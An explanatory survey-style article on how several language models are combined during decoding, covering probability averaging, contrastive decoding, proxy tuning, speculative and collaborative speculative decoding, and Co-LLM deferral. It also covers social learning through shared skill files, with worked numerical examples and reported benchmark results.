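# How language models decode together and learn from one another

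## What can language models share with one another?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Most people use one model at a time, but researchers and companies also run several on the same problem. In collaborative decoding, two or more models produce one text, and each writes or influences some of it. In social learning, a system built on a language model improves by using instruction, demonstrations or earlier findings from other such systems. Both require one model to pass something to another, and what it can pass depends on what it computes when predicting the next piece of text.

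### How a model writes a text

A language model works on numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokenized text so far is called the prefix. Different families of models often have different tokenizers and vocabularies, which makes it harder to combine their outputs.

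The network turns every token of the prefix into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. What a layer puts out for a token is a hidden state, typically a list of 4,096 numbers or more. From the last layer's hidden state for the last token, the network computes one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

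$$P(\text{token } i \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} \exp(z_j/t)}$$

The resulting set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The number $t$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens instead of spreading across the others.

The medicines and numbers in this example are invented. A patient takes medicine A every day, a doctor wants to add medicine B, and someone asks a model whether the patient should keep taking A. The model has written "The patient should" so far, and only three continuations matter: "continue", "stop" and "reduce". If their logits are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1, and 0.78, 0.19 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5.

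The program then has to pick a token. Greedy search takes the most probable one, here "continue". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "stop" would come up in about three runs out of ten at temperature 1. The program adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end. A different choice at one step therefore changes the distribution at every later step. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such procedures, uses "decoding" for everything that turns a model's output distributions into a finished text.

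Inside a layer, the attention mechanism compares the current token with all earlier ones. It computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. It matches the key against the current token and, where the match is strong, mixes the value into the result. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them in the KV cache to avoid repeating most of the work for each new token. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a different survey with almost the same title, divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decode, it writes one token at a time, reading the cache and adding one entry per token.

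A finished text therefore preserves only a small part of what the model computed. In the invented example, a reader who sees "continue" does not learn that "stop" was half as probable. Liu puts the information in one sampled token at no more than 15 to 17 bits, for vocabularies of roughly 33,000 to 131,000 entries, and the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden state's advantage, because capacity measures how much a list of numbers could hold, not how much of it another model can use. Liu also concedes that a message of many tokens carries far more than a single one.

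### From model to agent

On its own, a model maps a prefix to a distribution and keeps nothing afterwards. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it writes (a search, a calculation, a change to a file) and feeds the results back into the prefix. According to *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026), such agents reason, act, remember, and interact with their environment. Memory matters most for learning from others because it lets an agent keep what it has learned without changing the network's weights, the numbers set during training.

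Skill files have become a commonly shared form of memory. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, describe them as written procedures that an agent reads when it solves a task. In a widespread format, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), the file opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, followed by the instructions. The agent loads only the descriptions when it starts, using about 100 tokens for each, and reads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. A skill can be passed on by copying its folder, but *@skills* (2026) counted 54 different places in a project where 75 agent programs expect to find it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, found that the word "skill" is also used for program code, written lessons and small trained add-ons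 to a network.

### Three questions that sort the methods

Researchers have classified these methods in several ways. In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) sort them by the access they require, whether to a model's public interface, text, logits or weights. Liu covers only the exchange of internal states and sorts methods by what the sender transmits, which parts of the two models correspond, and how the receiver incorporates what it is sent. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "collaboration" for models with assigned roles and uses "ensemble" for models of equal status. A comparison that ranges from single probabilities to skill files is better organized by three questions: what passes between the models, when, and who or what decides.

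| What passes | When | Who or what decides | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | At every token of an answer | Usually a fixed rule, such as an average | Output distributions over one vocabulary |
| A single token | At some points within an answer | A trained router or a threshold on confidence | Control of the writing token by token |
| Hidden states or a KV cache | Within one answer, often when one agent hands over to the next | The designer, sometimes with a trained adapter | Access to the internals of both models |
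| Draft answers | Between rounds of work on one answer | The designer's schedule or a controlling program | Text |
| Lessons (instructions or examples) | Before the learner's own questions arrive | The designer, with some procedure for selecting lessons | Text |
| Skill files | Between attempts | The designer or the agents themselves | Text and a place to store it |

The last column explains much of current practice. *MoCo* (2026), a software library for research on model collaboration, includes a method that averages the next-token probabilities of several models, which works only if the models share a tokenizer and vocabulary. If entry 5,012 is "stop" in one vocabulary and a comma in the other, the average of their probabilities is meaningless. Sharing internal states requires even more, because the experimenter needs access to the internals of both networks, which companies that sell the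 use of a model through an interface do not allow. Text has neither problem. As of October 2026, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes natural-language text as the only channel that deployed agent systems use, because it is the only representation that all models have in common.

Collaborative decoding and social learning differ in when the shared information is used. In collaborative decoding, models share probabilities, single tokens or caches to produce the current answer, and these can be discarded once it is complete. The lessons and skill files shared in social learning remain available after the task that produced them, and an agent may use them on questions their author was never given.

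In the simplest arrangement, the designer writes a rule in advance that determines which model contributes. A router is a component that selects which model writes the next token or handles the task. Feng and colleagues describe routers that developers train on human preferences between models' answers and that pick a model from the question alone, before any candidate has run. They contrast these with cascades, in which a small model answers first and a rule passes the question to a larger one if the answer looks poor. Models can also hand over within a sentence, which researchers call deferral. Co-LLM, for example, learns when one model should leave the next token to another. The categories can overlap, as in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), where the router selects a model and also adds its own logits to that model's. At the other extreme, each agent in Jha and colleagues'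 experiments chooses for itself whether to copy, and from whom.

### Expert layers and merged weights

Two techniques with similar names belong elsewhere, although Feng and colleagues count both as collaboration at the level of weights. The first is the mixture-of-experts layer, in which a small gating component sends each token's hidden state to a few of several parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and combines their outputs. Some developers train the experts separately on different subjects before joining them. But the joined experts share one tokenizer and one final set of logits, and none of them could write a sentence alone, so together they form a single model with one next-token distribution.

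In merging, engineers average the weights of several networks, or add and subtract them in some other proportion, to make one new network before anyone asks it a question. *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (2025) distinguishes merging, which combines parameters into one model, from ensembling, which combines the outputs of models that stay separate. Merging often requires networks of the same architecture, as *MoCo* notes. Openly available fine-tuned models have made it popular enough to have its own survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The merged network needs no more computing resources to run than one of its sources. The original models don't need to be running when it answers, and they exchange no messages that could be observed.

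### One medical question, four arrangements

The question about medicines A and B shows how much the choice of channel matters when someone later wants to trace where an answer came from.

In joint decoding, language models can share their probabilities for the next token. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) tested this kind of method by fusing the output distributions of several models on sets of exam questions, including medical ones. In a simple case with two models, the text so far is "The patient should". A general model gives "continue", "stop" and "reduce" the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a second model, further trained on medical texts, gives them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The averages are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so greedy search picks "stop". An observer who has only the answer cannot tell that two models took part or that they disagreed. An observer who also has a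 log of both distributions at every step can work out that the general model alone would have written "continue". The log is harder to interpret from the next token on, because both models now have "stop" in their prefix. If the general model then gives a high probability to words that justify stopping, it is continuing from a word that was chosen because of the medical model.

Cache passing suits a different division of labour, in which one agent processes the patient's long record and a second writes the answer. The second agent receives the first one's KV cache instead of a written summary. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes the procedure. At each layer, the program joins the first agent's stored keys and values to those of the second agent's own instructions, then renumbers the positions so that the whole forms one continuous sequence. The second agent continues writing from there. This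 works because a transformer's next token depends on the stored keys and values, whatever text they came from. The method assumes that both agents have the same parameters and encode positions in the same way. An observer can read the record and the answer, but the cache is a large block of numbers, which an operator can store but no one can read without special tools. If the handover weakened the influence of an important line in the record, no text would show that this had happened.

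Exchanging drafts leaves the fullest written record. Three models each write an answer, receive the other two, and write again. Suppose two of them recommend "continue" in the first round and all three recommend "stop" in the second. An observer can read all six drafts, see which models changed their recommendation, and find the argument they had received before they did. Liu points out that such an exchange doubles as an audit log. However, the drafts alone don't show whether a model changed its answer because of the argument, the tone, or chance in sampling. Exchanging drafts can also spread one model's errors to the others, which Feng and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the approach.

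A skill file lets one agent influence another's answer long before the question is asked. Suppose that some weeks earlier, an agent at another clinic worked through many questions about pairs of medicines and wrote itself a procedure: look up both names in the clinic's interaction list and quote the entry before recommending anything. A second agent copied the skill folder, changed a line and now answers the question about A and B. The observer can read both versions of the procedure in full and compare them word by word. But the answer may not show whether the second agent loaded the file or followed it, so the observer also needs a record of the agent's steps. If the changed line was a mistake, finding its source means tracing the file back through every agent that passed it on.

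### Where the term "social learning" comes from

The phrase "social learning" comes from psychology. Neal Miller and John Dollard used it in *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941), where they treated imitation as a habit built up by rewards. Albert Bandura and Richard Walters gave it its more familiar meaning in *Social Learning and Personality Development* (1963), objecting that theories based on reward explain poorly how people first do something new. In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), Bandura held that people acquire new behaviour through direct experience or by observing others, and that observation often spares them harmful mistakes. He argued, for example, that children should not be taught to swim by trial and error. He distinguished live models, who demonstrate a behaviour, from verbal instruction, which describes it, and from symbolic models in books and films.

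Computer scientists used the term "social learning" before they applied it to language models. Ferrarotti and colleagues review work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In one 2021 study they cover, agents that shared an environment with experts picked up complex skills that training alone did not produce. In *Social Learning* (2023), Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues applied the idea to language models at Google. Their teacher models write instructions (Bandura's verbal instruction) or make up examples (his live models) for a student model. The paper credits the theory to "Bandura & Walters (1977)", but 1977 is the date of a later book that Bandura wrote alone.

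Later papers use the term "social learning" in two ways. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) defines it broadly, as any learning influenced by another individual or that individual's products. By that standard, ordinary training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of texts that people wrote, is arguably already a form of imitation, and the term no longer distinguishes one method from another. The narrower sense, learning from other agents after training is over, is more useful for comparing methods. Jha and colleagues use that sense but draw on the study of animal behaviour and cultural evolution. Researchers in that field start from a conflict of interest: copying helps only if somebody has searched independently, and each individual would prefer that somebody else did the searching. Google's teachers share their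 lessons because the designers built them to, whereas the agents of Jha and colleagues each pursue their own reward, and copying uses up some of the limited tokens they also need for acting.

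## How are several models' next-token probabilities combined?

When two models share a vocabulary, a program can combine their next-token probabilities with simple arithmetic before it picks a token, and the choice of arithmetic can change which token it picks. Suppose there are three possible tokens. Model A gives them the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and model B gives them (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Averaging the probabilities ranks token 1 first, as each model does alone, but subtracting B's probabilities from A's ranks token 2 first.

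### Averaging

If model $i$ gives token $x$ the probability $p_i(x)$, a weighted average is

$$r(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, p_i(x), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Combining A and B with equal weights gives (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The designer usually fixes the weights in advance. But the survey *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024) describes a method that computes them from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

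Researchers combine models' predictions in the hope that the models make different errors, some of which will cancel. The measured gains are small, and often there are none. *Speculate, then Collaborate* (Wang, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with single models on four pairs of small open models and five benchmarks. In every pair, the average scored below the better model, and in one pair it scored below both. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune this baseline. But the results in *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) are not much better. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, an averaging method scored 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for the better single model.

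Besides improving accuracy, averaging can serve other purposes. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* describes work that mixes a small, benign model's probabilities into a large model's to reduce the effects of poisoned training data or copyrighted text in the large model.

### Subtracting a weak model

An average gives a weak model's mistakes some influence over the result. Contrastive decoding instead treats the weak model as a sample of what to avoid. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do. They scored each token by how much more probable the large model makes it:

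$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_A(x) - \log p_B(x)$$

In the example, token 1 scores log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18, token 2 scores log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 and token 3 scores log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. Token 2 scores highest because A gives it twice the probability that B does, even though A gives token 1 a slightly higher probability.

The bare score can be far too high for rare tokens. In one case from Li and colleagues, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Because the ratio of these tiny probabilities is in the tens of thousands, the token got the highest score. The score can also be too low for easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave a probability near 0.99 to the ending that completes "unicorn", so its score was almost zero. The method therefore considers only tokens that the large model rates at least a tenth as probable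 as its top token. In the example this threshold is 0.05, and all three tokens meet it.

Li and colleagues had models with up to 13 billion parameters continue passages from news, Wikipedia and stories, and used the smallest model of the same family for the subtraction. Human raters judged the resulting text more coherent 2.6 times as often as they favored text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens. Its vocabulary was about as varied or slightly less varied.

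Later versions control the strength of the subtraction with a multiplier $\mu$, so the combined distribution is the softmax of A's logits minus $\mu$ times B's. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls $\mu = 0.1$ the most common setting. This makes only a small correction. In the example, token 1 still leads by 0.47 to 0.42, and token 2 overtakes it only when $\mu$ exceeds about 0.2. The less desirable distribution can also come from the same model. The survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues lists methods that contrast one model's output with and without a supporting document, or under two opposite prompts.

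### Adding the effect of tuning

Developers fine-tune a model to make it follow instructions or handle a specialist subject, which is expensive for a large model and impossible for anyone without access to its weights. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tune a small model instead, measure how the tuning changed its logits, and add that change to the logits of the large one:

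$$P(x) = \text{softmax}\big[\, s_{\text{large}}(x) + s_{\text{small, tuned}}(x) - s_{\text{small, untuned}}(x) \,\big]$$

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities and subtracting them divides, up to normalization. Suppose a large model A gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), a small untuned model B gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and C, a tuned version of B, gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Adding C's logits to A's and subtracting B's gives token 1 a score of 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25. The other two tokens score 1.2 and 0.05, and dividing all three scores by their sum gives about (0.17, 0.80, 0.03). Tuning tripled the small model's probability for token 2 and halved it for token 1, and the calculation multiplies A's probabilities by the same factors before normalizing.

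| Distribution | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Token 1 |
| B (small, untuned) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Token 1 |
| C (small, tuned) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Token 2 |
| Equal average of A and B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Token 1 |
| A contrasted against B ($\mu = 1$) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Token 2 |
| A proxy-tuned with C and B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.03 | Token 2 |

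Liu and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using the chat and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter model as the small pair. On average, the method closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's own chat version, but results varied widely by task. On open-ended questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the proxy-tuned model scored 85.1 and the chat model 79.6. On arithmetic word problems, the base model solved 9.6%, the proxy-tuned model 32.0% and the chat model 51.8%, so the method closed just over half of the gap. It did worse still on programming, where the small tuned code model working alone beat the larger models it was steering in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger model's general training adds little once the small one has specialised.

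The method runs three models for every token and needs the large model's logits, which companies seldom provide in full. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events using only the five highest log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned.

### When the tokenizers differ

All these sums need matching vocabularies, and researchers have tried several ways to align those that differ. *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024) takes the model with the largest vocabulary as a pivot and projects the other models' distributions onto it, using learned relations between tokens. Others merge all the vocabularies into one. In the version that *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes, each model gives probability zero to any token it lacks, and the program retokenizes the text so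 far with each model's own tokenizer before the next step. Yun and colleagues describe two more approaches. DeePEn merges the distributions in a shared space and maps the result back, while UniTE aligns only each model's most probable tokens.

Aligning the vocabularies doesn't fully solve the problem, because the chosen token also becomes part of the prefix. Yun and colleagues give the example of the name "Sofia", which one model splits into "So" plus a remainder and another encodes as a single token. If the combined distribution yields "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment that would rarely have appeared in its training data, and its next prediction may be nonsense. In their example, it produced a stray accented character, which then kept recurring.

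Such errors do little harm when the answer is a single letter, but they accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Yun and colleagues found that two models scored 72.4% and 74.8% alone, but only 59.6% when UniTE combined them at every token.

Their remedy, SAFE, combines the models only where it is safe and useful. One model drafts several tokens, and the others check them in a single run. SAFE doesn't combine distributions right after a token that cuts across another model's token boundaries. It also skips any position where all the checking models would have picked the drafted token, or where that token's average probability exceeds one half, since no other token can then have a higher average. Token 1 in the example, at 0.55, meets this last condition. With these checks, the same pair of models scored 77.6% on MATH500, 2.8 points above the better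 model alone. Yun and colleagues also report gains when SAFE combined distributions for fewer than 1% of tokens, so most of the benefit of averaging seems to come from a few positions.

Two other approaches avoid aligning the vocabularies. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) lets each model write in its own tokens and changes the search so that the models all produce the same text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts every model's output into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text and which all models have in common. This made proxy tuning possible across model families. Combining a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model consistently gave better results than either the Llama model or the small tuned model alone.

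### Speculative decoding

Even with a shared vocabulary, averaging is slow because each model must run a forward pass (one full run through the network) for every token. Using $n$ equally large models therefore takes about $n$ times as long as using one. The best-known way to reduce this time comes from a technique for speeding up a single model.

Speculative decoding, which two teams published in 2023, exploits a peculiarity of the hardware. While a model writes, the processor spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so a forward pass that checks five tokens takes hardly longer than one that produces a single token. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the procedure. A small draft model writes several tokens one after another, and the large target model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass. If the draft model gave a token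 probability $q(x)$ and the target gives it $p(x)$, the program accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is proportional to $\max(p(x) - q(x), 0)$. If every token passes, the target's forward pass also provides one more, called the bonus token. The output follows the target's distribution exactly, however poor the draft model is. A poor draft model only makes decoding slower, because the target rejects more of its tokens. Under greedy search, according to *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), a drafted token passes if the target would have picked it.

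*Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding* (2025) notes that the draft and target models must share a vocabulary. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a common shortcut that draws the replacement token from the target's full distribution instead of the exact residual, which makes the output only approximately correct.

### Checking proposals against the average

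In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model has no influence on the final text. Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that the proof still works if any other distribution replaces the target's, including an average that includes the draft model's distribution. They named the method Collaborative decoding via Speculation (CoS) and published it under the new title *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation*.

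In the example, B drafts and the program checks each proposed token against the average of A and B, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). It accepts token 1 with probability 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, and token 3 with probability 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. It always accepts token 2, which is more probable in the average than under B. The program therefore rejects token 1 in 5% of all cases and token 3 in another 5%. The replacement is always token 2, because no other token is more probable in the average than under B.

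| Token | B proposes it | Accepted if proposed | Proposed and accepted | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The totals equal the average, although the program sampled first from B alone. This holds in general. If $r$ is the combined distribution, a token enters the text as an accepted proposal with probability $\min(q, r)$ and as a replacement with probability $\max(r - q, 0)$, and these always add up to $r$. The shortcut with the full distribution would have given (0.605, 0.23, 0.165), which is too close to B.

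B's proposals pass 90% of the time here. Had the program checked them against A alone, they would have passed only 80% of the time. An average can never be far from a model that is part of it, and Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that the acceptance rate $\alpha$ is at least the draft model's weight in the average. If one call to the draft model takes $c$ times as long as one call to the other model, and it drafts $\gamma$ tokens per round, the expected speed-up over ordinary averaging is

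$$\frac{(1-\alpha^{\gamma})(1+c)}{(1-\alpha)(1+c\gamma)}$$

For an acceptance rate of 0.9 and five drafted tokens, this is 3.0 if B takes a tenth of A's time but only 1.37 if they take the same time.

To gain more speed when the models are similar in size, CoS also uses the bonus token. This token comes from A's distribution rather than the average, so CoS can't add it to the text without checking it. Instead, CoS treats the token as A's proposal, and B checks it in its next forward pass while producing its own bonus token. When the models alternate like this, one token at a time, the theoretical speed-up in the example rises from 1.37 to 1.82.

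In experiments with pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families, CoS ran 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast as ordinary averaging. With three models it ran 1.27 to 1.85 times as fast, while plain speculative decoding with a fixed draft model made the same three models slower. The speed-up was largest for code and smallest for news summaries, probably because a summary can continue in more acceptable ways, so the models agree less often. For contrastive decoding, the speed-up ranged from 1.11 to 2.23 times. In an experiment in the appendix, one pair of very unequal models reached 3.95 times.

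All these figures are relative to the ordinary combination, which is slow. Two equally large models take about twice as long as one, so a pair that CoS speeds up by a factor of 1.34 to 1.62 still runs at two thirds to four fifths of a single model's speed. CoS doesn't improve the answers either, because it reproduces the combined distribution exactly, including its errors. When Fu and colleagues averaged a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, increasing the smaller model's weight sped up generation but steadily lowered the scores.

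### Replacing tokens by rule

Collaborative Speculative Decoding (CoSD) has almost the same name and appeared at the same conference, but it isn't designed to follow a known distribution. In Wang and colleagues' method, too, one model drafts tokens and a second, the assistant, checks them in parallel. The method replaces a drafted token with the assistant's top choice if the two tokens differ, the draft model gave its token a probability below 0.5, and the assistant gave its own token more than half the probability the draft model gave the drafted token. The draft model then continues from the replacement.

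Suppose A drafts and C, the tuned small model, assists. A's top choice is token 1 at 0.5, and C's is token 2 at 0.6. Their average is (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), so greedy search on the average would pick token 2. CoSD keeps token 1 because 0.5 is not below the threshold. If A had given token 1 a probability of 0.49, CoSD would have switched to token 2. The output changes abruptly at a threshold the designer chose. Wang and colleagues describe the rule as preferring the more confident model, but with their factor of one half, an assistant's token at 0.25 can replace a draft token at 0.45.

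They also tried replacing the rule with a small decision tree that takes the two probabilities as input and selects which model's token to keep. To train it, they ran both models over reference answers and recorded, at each token, which model had predicted the correct continuation. Three examples were enough to produce a usable tree.

The table gives average scores over five benchmarks of general knowledge, arithmetic, programming, common sense and truthfulness. Wang and colleagues report an average of 47.85 for the Llama 3 draft model, but their five scores for it average 51.85, so the table uses 51.85.

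| Pair | Draft model alone | Assistant alone | Averaging | CoSD, rule | CoSD, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned Mistral 7B models | 50.79 | 50.58 | 49.62 | 52.41 | 51.24 |
| Two fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models | 51.85 | 55.77 | 55.09 | 56.77 | 55.74 |
| Mistral 7B and a mathematical version | 46.37 | 42.83 | 45.94 | 52.16 | 49.77 |
| TinyLlama and Llama 2 Chat | 27.05 | 37.10 | 33.68 | 35.71 | 35.53 |

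In their abstract, Wang and colleagues claim improvements of up to 10% over existing methods. The rule scored 1.6, 1.0 and 5.8 points higher than the better single model in the first three pairs and 1.4 points lower in the last. They used shortened versions of most benchmarks and give no margins of error, so only the gain of 5.8 looks safely larger than chance. They concede that CoSD offers nothing when one of two similar-sized models is clearly better. Their comparison with speculative decoding deserves little weight. Speculative decoding should reproduce the assistant's scores, but their version scored only 14.02 on programming, where the assistant alone scored 31.10. The formula they print compares the probabilities of two different tokens, which would remove the guarantee that the scores match.

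Combining models can correct errors that each makes alone. In one arithmetic problem, the task was to find the price of a delivery order with a 20% fee and a tip, and the correct answer was $29. The draft model alone calculated 20% of $20 as $10 and answered $45. The assistant alone calculated the fee correctly but got the final sum wrong and answered $35. Together they reached $29, because the assistant's tokens corrected the fee and the draft model's step-by-step layout made the final sum easier. But on a multiple-choice question, a more confident assistant replaced the draft model's correct option with a wrong one.

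When the models have different tokenizers, CoSD converts the draft back into text and tokenizes it again for the assistant. In three of four such tests, it scored lower than the better model. CoSD took 132 milliseconds per token with the rule and 136 with the tree, compared with 131 for the flawed version of speculative decoding. Wang and colleagues give no time for a single model or for averaging, so these figures do not show how much time CoSD saves.

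### Picking one model at random

A year after CoS, *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with it, introduced a much simpler way to sample from an average. For each token, the program picks one model at random, using the averaging weights as the probabilities, and samples from that model alone. In the example, A and B are equally likely to be picked, so token 1 appears with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55, exactly as in the average. No model has to check another's proposals, and the program can log which model produced each token.

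The practical difficulty is that an idle model's KV cache lacks entries for the tokens it skipped. The program waits until that model's turn, then computes all the missing entries in one forward pass, which takes about as long as producing one token. Fu and colleagues (2026) report speeds 1.78 to 2.68 times those of ordinary averaging, close to the speed of a single model. Running the models in parallel on separate devices had helped only a little, because the devices had to communicate after every token.

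The shortcut works for sampling but not for greedy search, which needs the whole average to find the most probable token. It also cannot replace contrastive decoding or proxy tuning. Picking a model at random can never give a token a higher probability than the highest that any of the models gives it, whereas proxy tuning gave token 2 a probability of 0.80 when none of the three models went above 0.60. CoS remains useful for contrastive decoding and other combinations that are not averages.

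A program that picks models at random is also a router, but a crude one that ignores the text. In their comparison of methods, Fu and colleagues rate averaging lower for quality and expect better results from a trained router, which uses the prefix to choose a model.

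## How does a system decide which model writes the next token?

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, built a trained router into one of the models it chooses between. Their system, Co-LLM, pairs a small base model, which they fine-tune for the task, with a larger or more specialized assistant, which they leave unchanged. At each token, the base model either writes or defers to the assistant. It learns when to defer from ordinary training examples, each a question with a correct answer, without labels for which tokens to hand over.

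### Learning when to defer

Co-LLM represents the choice of model by a variable $Z$, which is 0 when the base model writes the token and 1 when the assistant does. The training examples contain no values of $Z$, so the training procedure weighs both possibilities. If $d$ is the probability of deferring, the correct next token $x$ has the likelihood

$$P(x) = (1-d)\,p_{\text{base}}(x) + d\,p_{\text{asst}}(x)$$

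This is called the marginal likelihood because it sums over the values of the hidden variable. Suppose the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the assistant gives it 0.8, and the deferral probability is 0.7. The likelihood is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. Training makes correct tokens more likely, and in this case more deferral helps. Raising the deferral probability to 0.8 would raise the likelihood to 0.66.

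The assistant contributes 0.56 of the 0.59, so if the system produced the correct token, the probability that the assistant wrote it is 0.56/0.59, or 0.95. Each training step raises the deferral score in proportion to the gap between this 0.95 and the current 0.70. If the two models' probabilities were swapped, the likelihood would be 0.31 and the assistant's share only 0.23, so training would lower the score. If both models give the correct token the same probability, the score doesn't change.

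Training on this token also changes the base model's predictions, but only about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning would, because the base model contributed just 5% of the likelihood. This lets training focus the base model on the tokens it will write itself. Shen and colleagues hoped that this would also make it invent fewer facts, but with the assistant switched off, it did no better than a model fine-tuned in the usual way.

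A very small component, the deferral head, computes $d$. It multiplies each number in the base model's last hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To initialize the head, Shen and colleagues labelled the tokens that the assistant's top choice got right and the base model's top choice got wrong, then trained the head alone to recognize them. The head could depart from these labels during the main training.

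When Co-LLM writes an answer, it compares $d$ with a threshold. If $d$ is above the threshold, the assistant writes its most probable token. Otherwise, the base model writes its own most probable token. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write the token in the example. Shen and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each task by trying eleven settings on a few dozen validation problems. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.80, so $d$ works better for ranking tokens than as a literal probability.

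### What Co-LLM gained

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base model. One assistant was Llemma, a 34-billion-parameter model with further training on mathematics. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| System | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Tokens for which the largest model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 7B alone | 34.5 | 7.6 | All |
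| Llemma 34B alone | 14.5 | 6.3 | All |
| Co-LLM, Llama 7B with Llemma 34B | 43.5 | 24.5 | About 30% on GSM8K, 80% on MATH |
| Proxy tuning of Llemma 34B with a Llama 7B pair | 30.0 | 20.9 | All |
| Proxy tuning of Llemma 34B with a Llemma 7B pair | 58.5 | 23.7 | All |
| Fine-tuned Llama 70B alone | 52.5 | 11.7 | All |

On MATH, the pair did far better than either model alone. Llemma had more mathematical knowledge but had not been tuned to answer questions, and when it wrote one answer entirely by itself, it only repeated the instructions. The fine-tuned base model supplied the form of a solution. When asked to evaluate $a^3 \cdot a^2$ for $a = 5$, the base model alone answered 125, whereas the pair reached the correct answer, 3,125, when Llemma wrote about 40% of the tokens. Shen and colleagues call this pattern template filling. It also appeared with a medical assistant model, which supplied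 the names of a drug's two active ingredients in a sentence that the base model had laid out.

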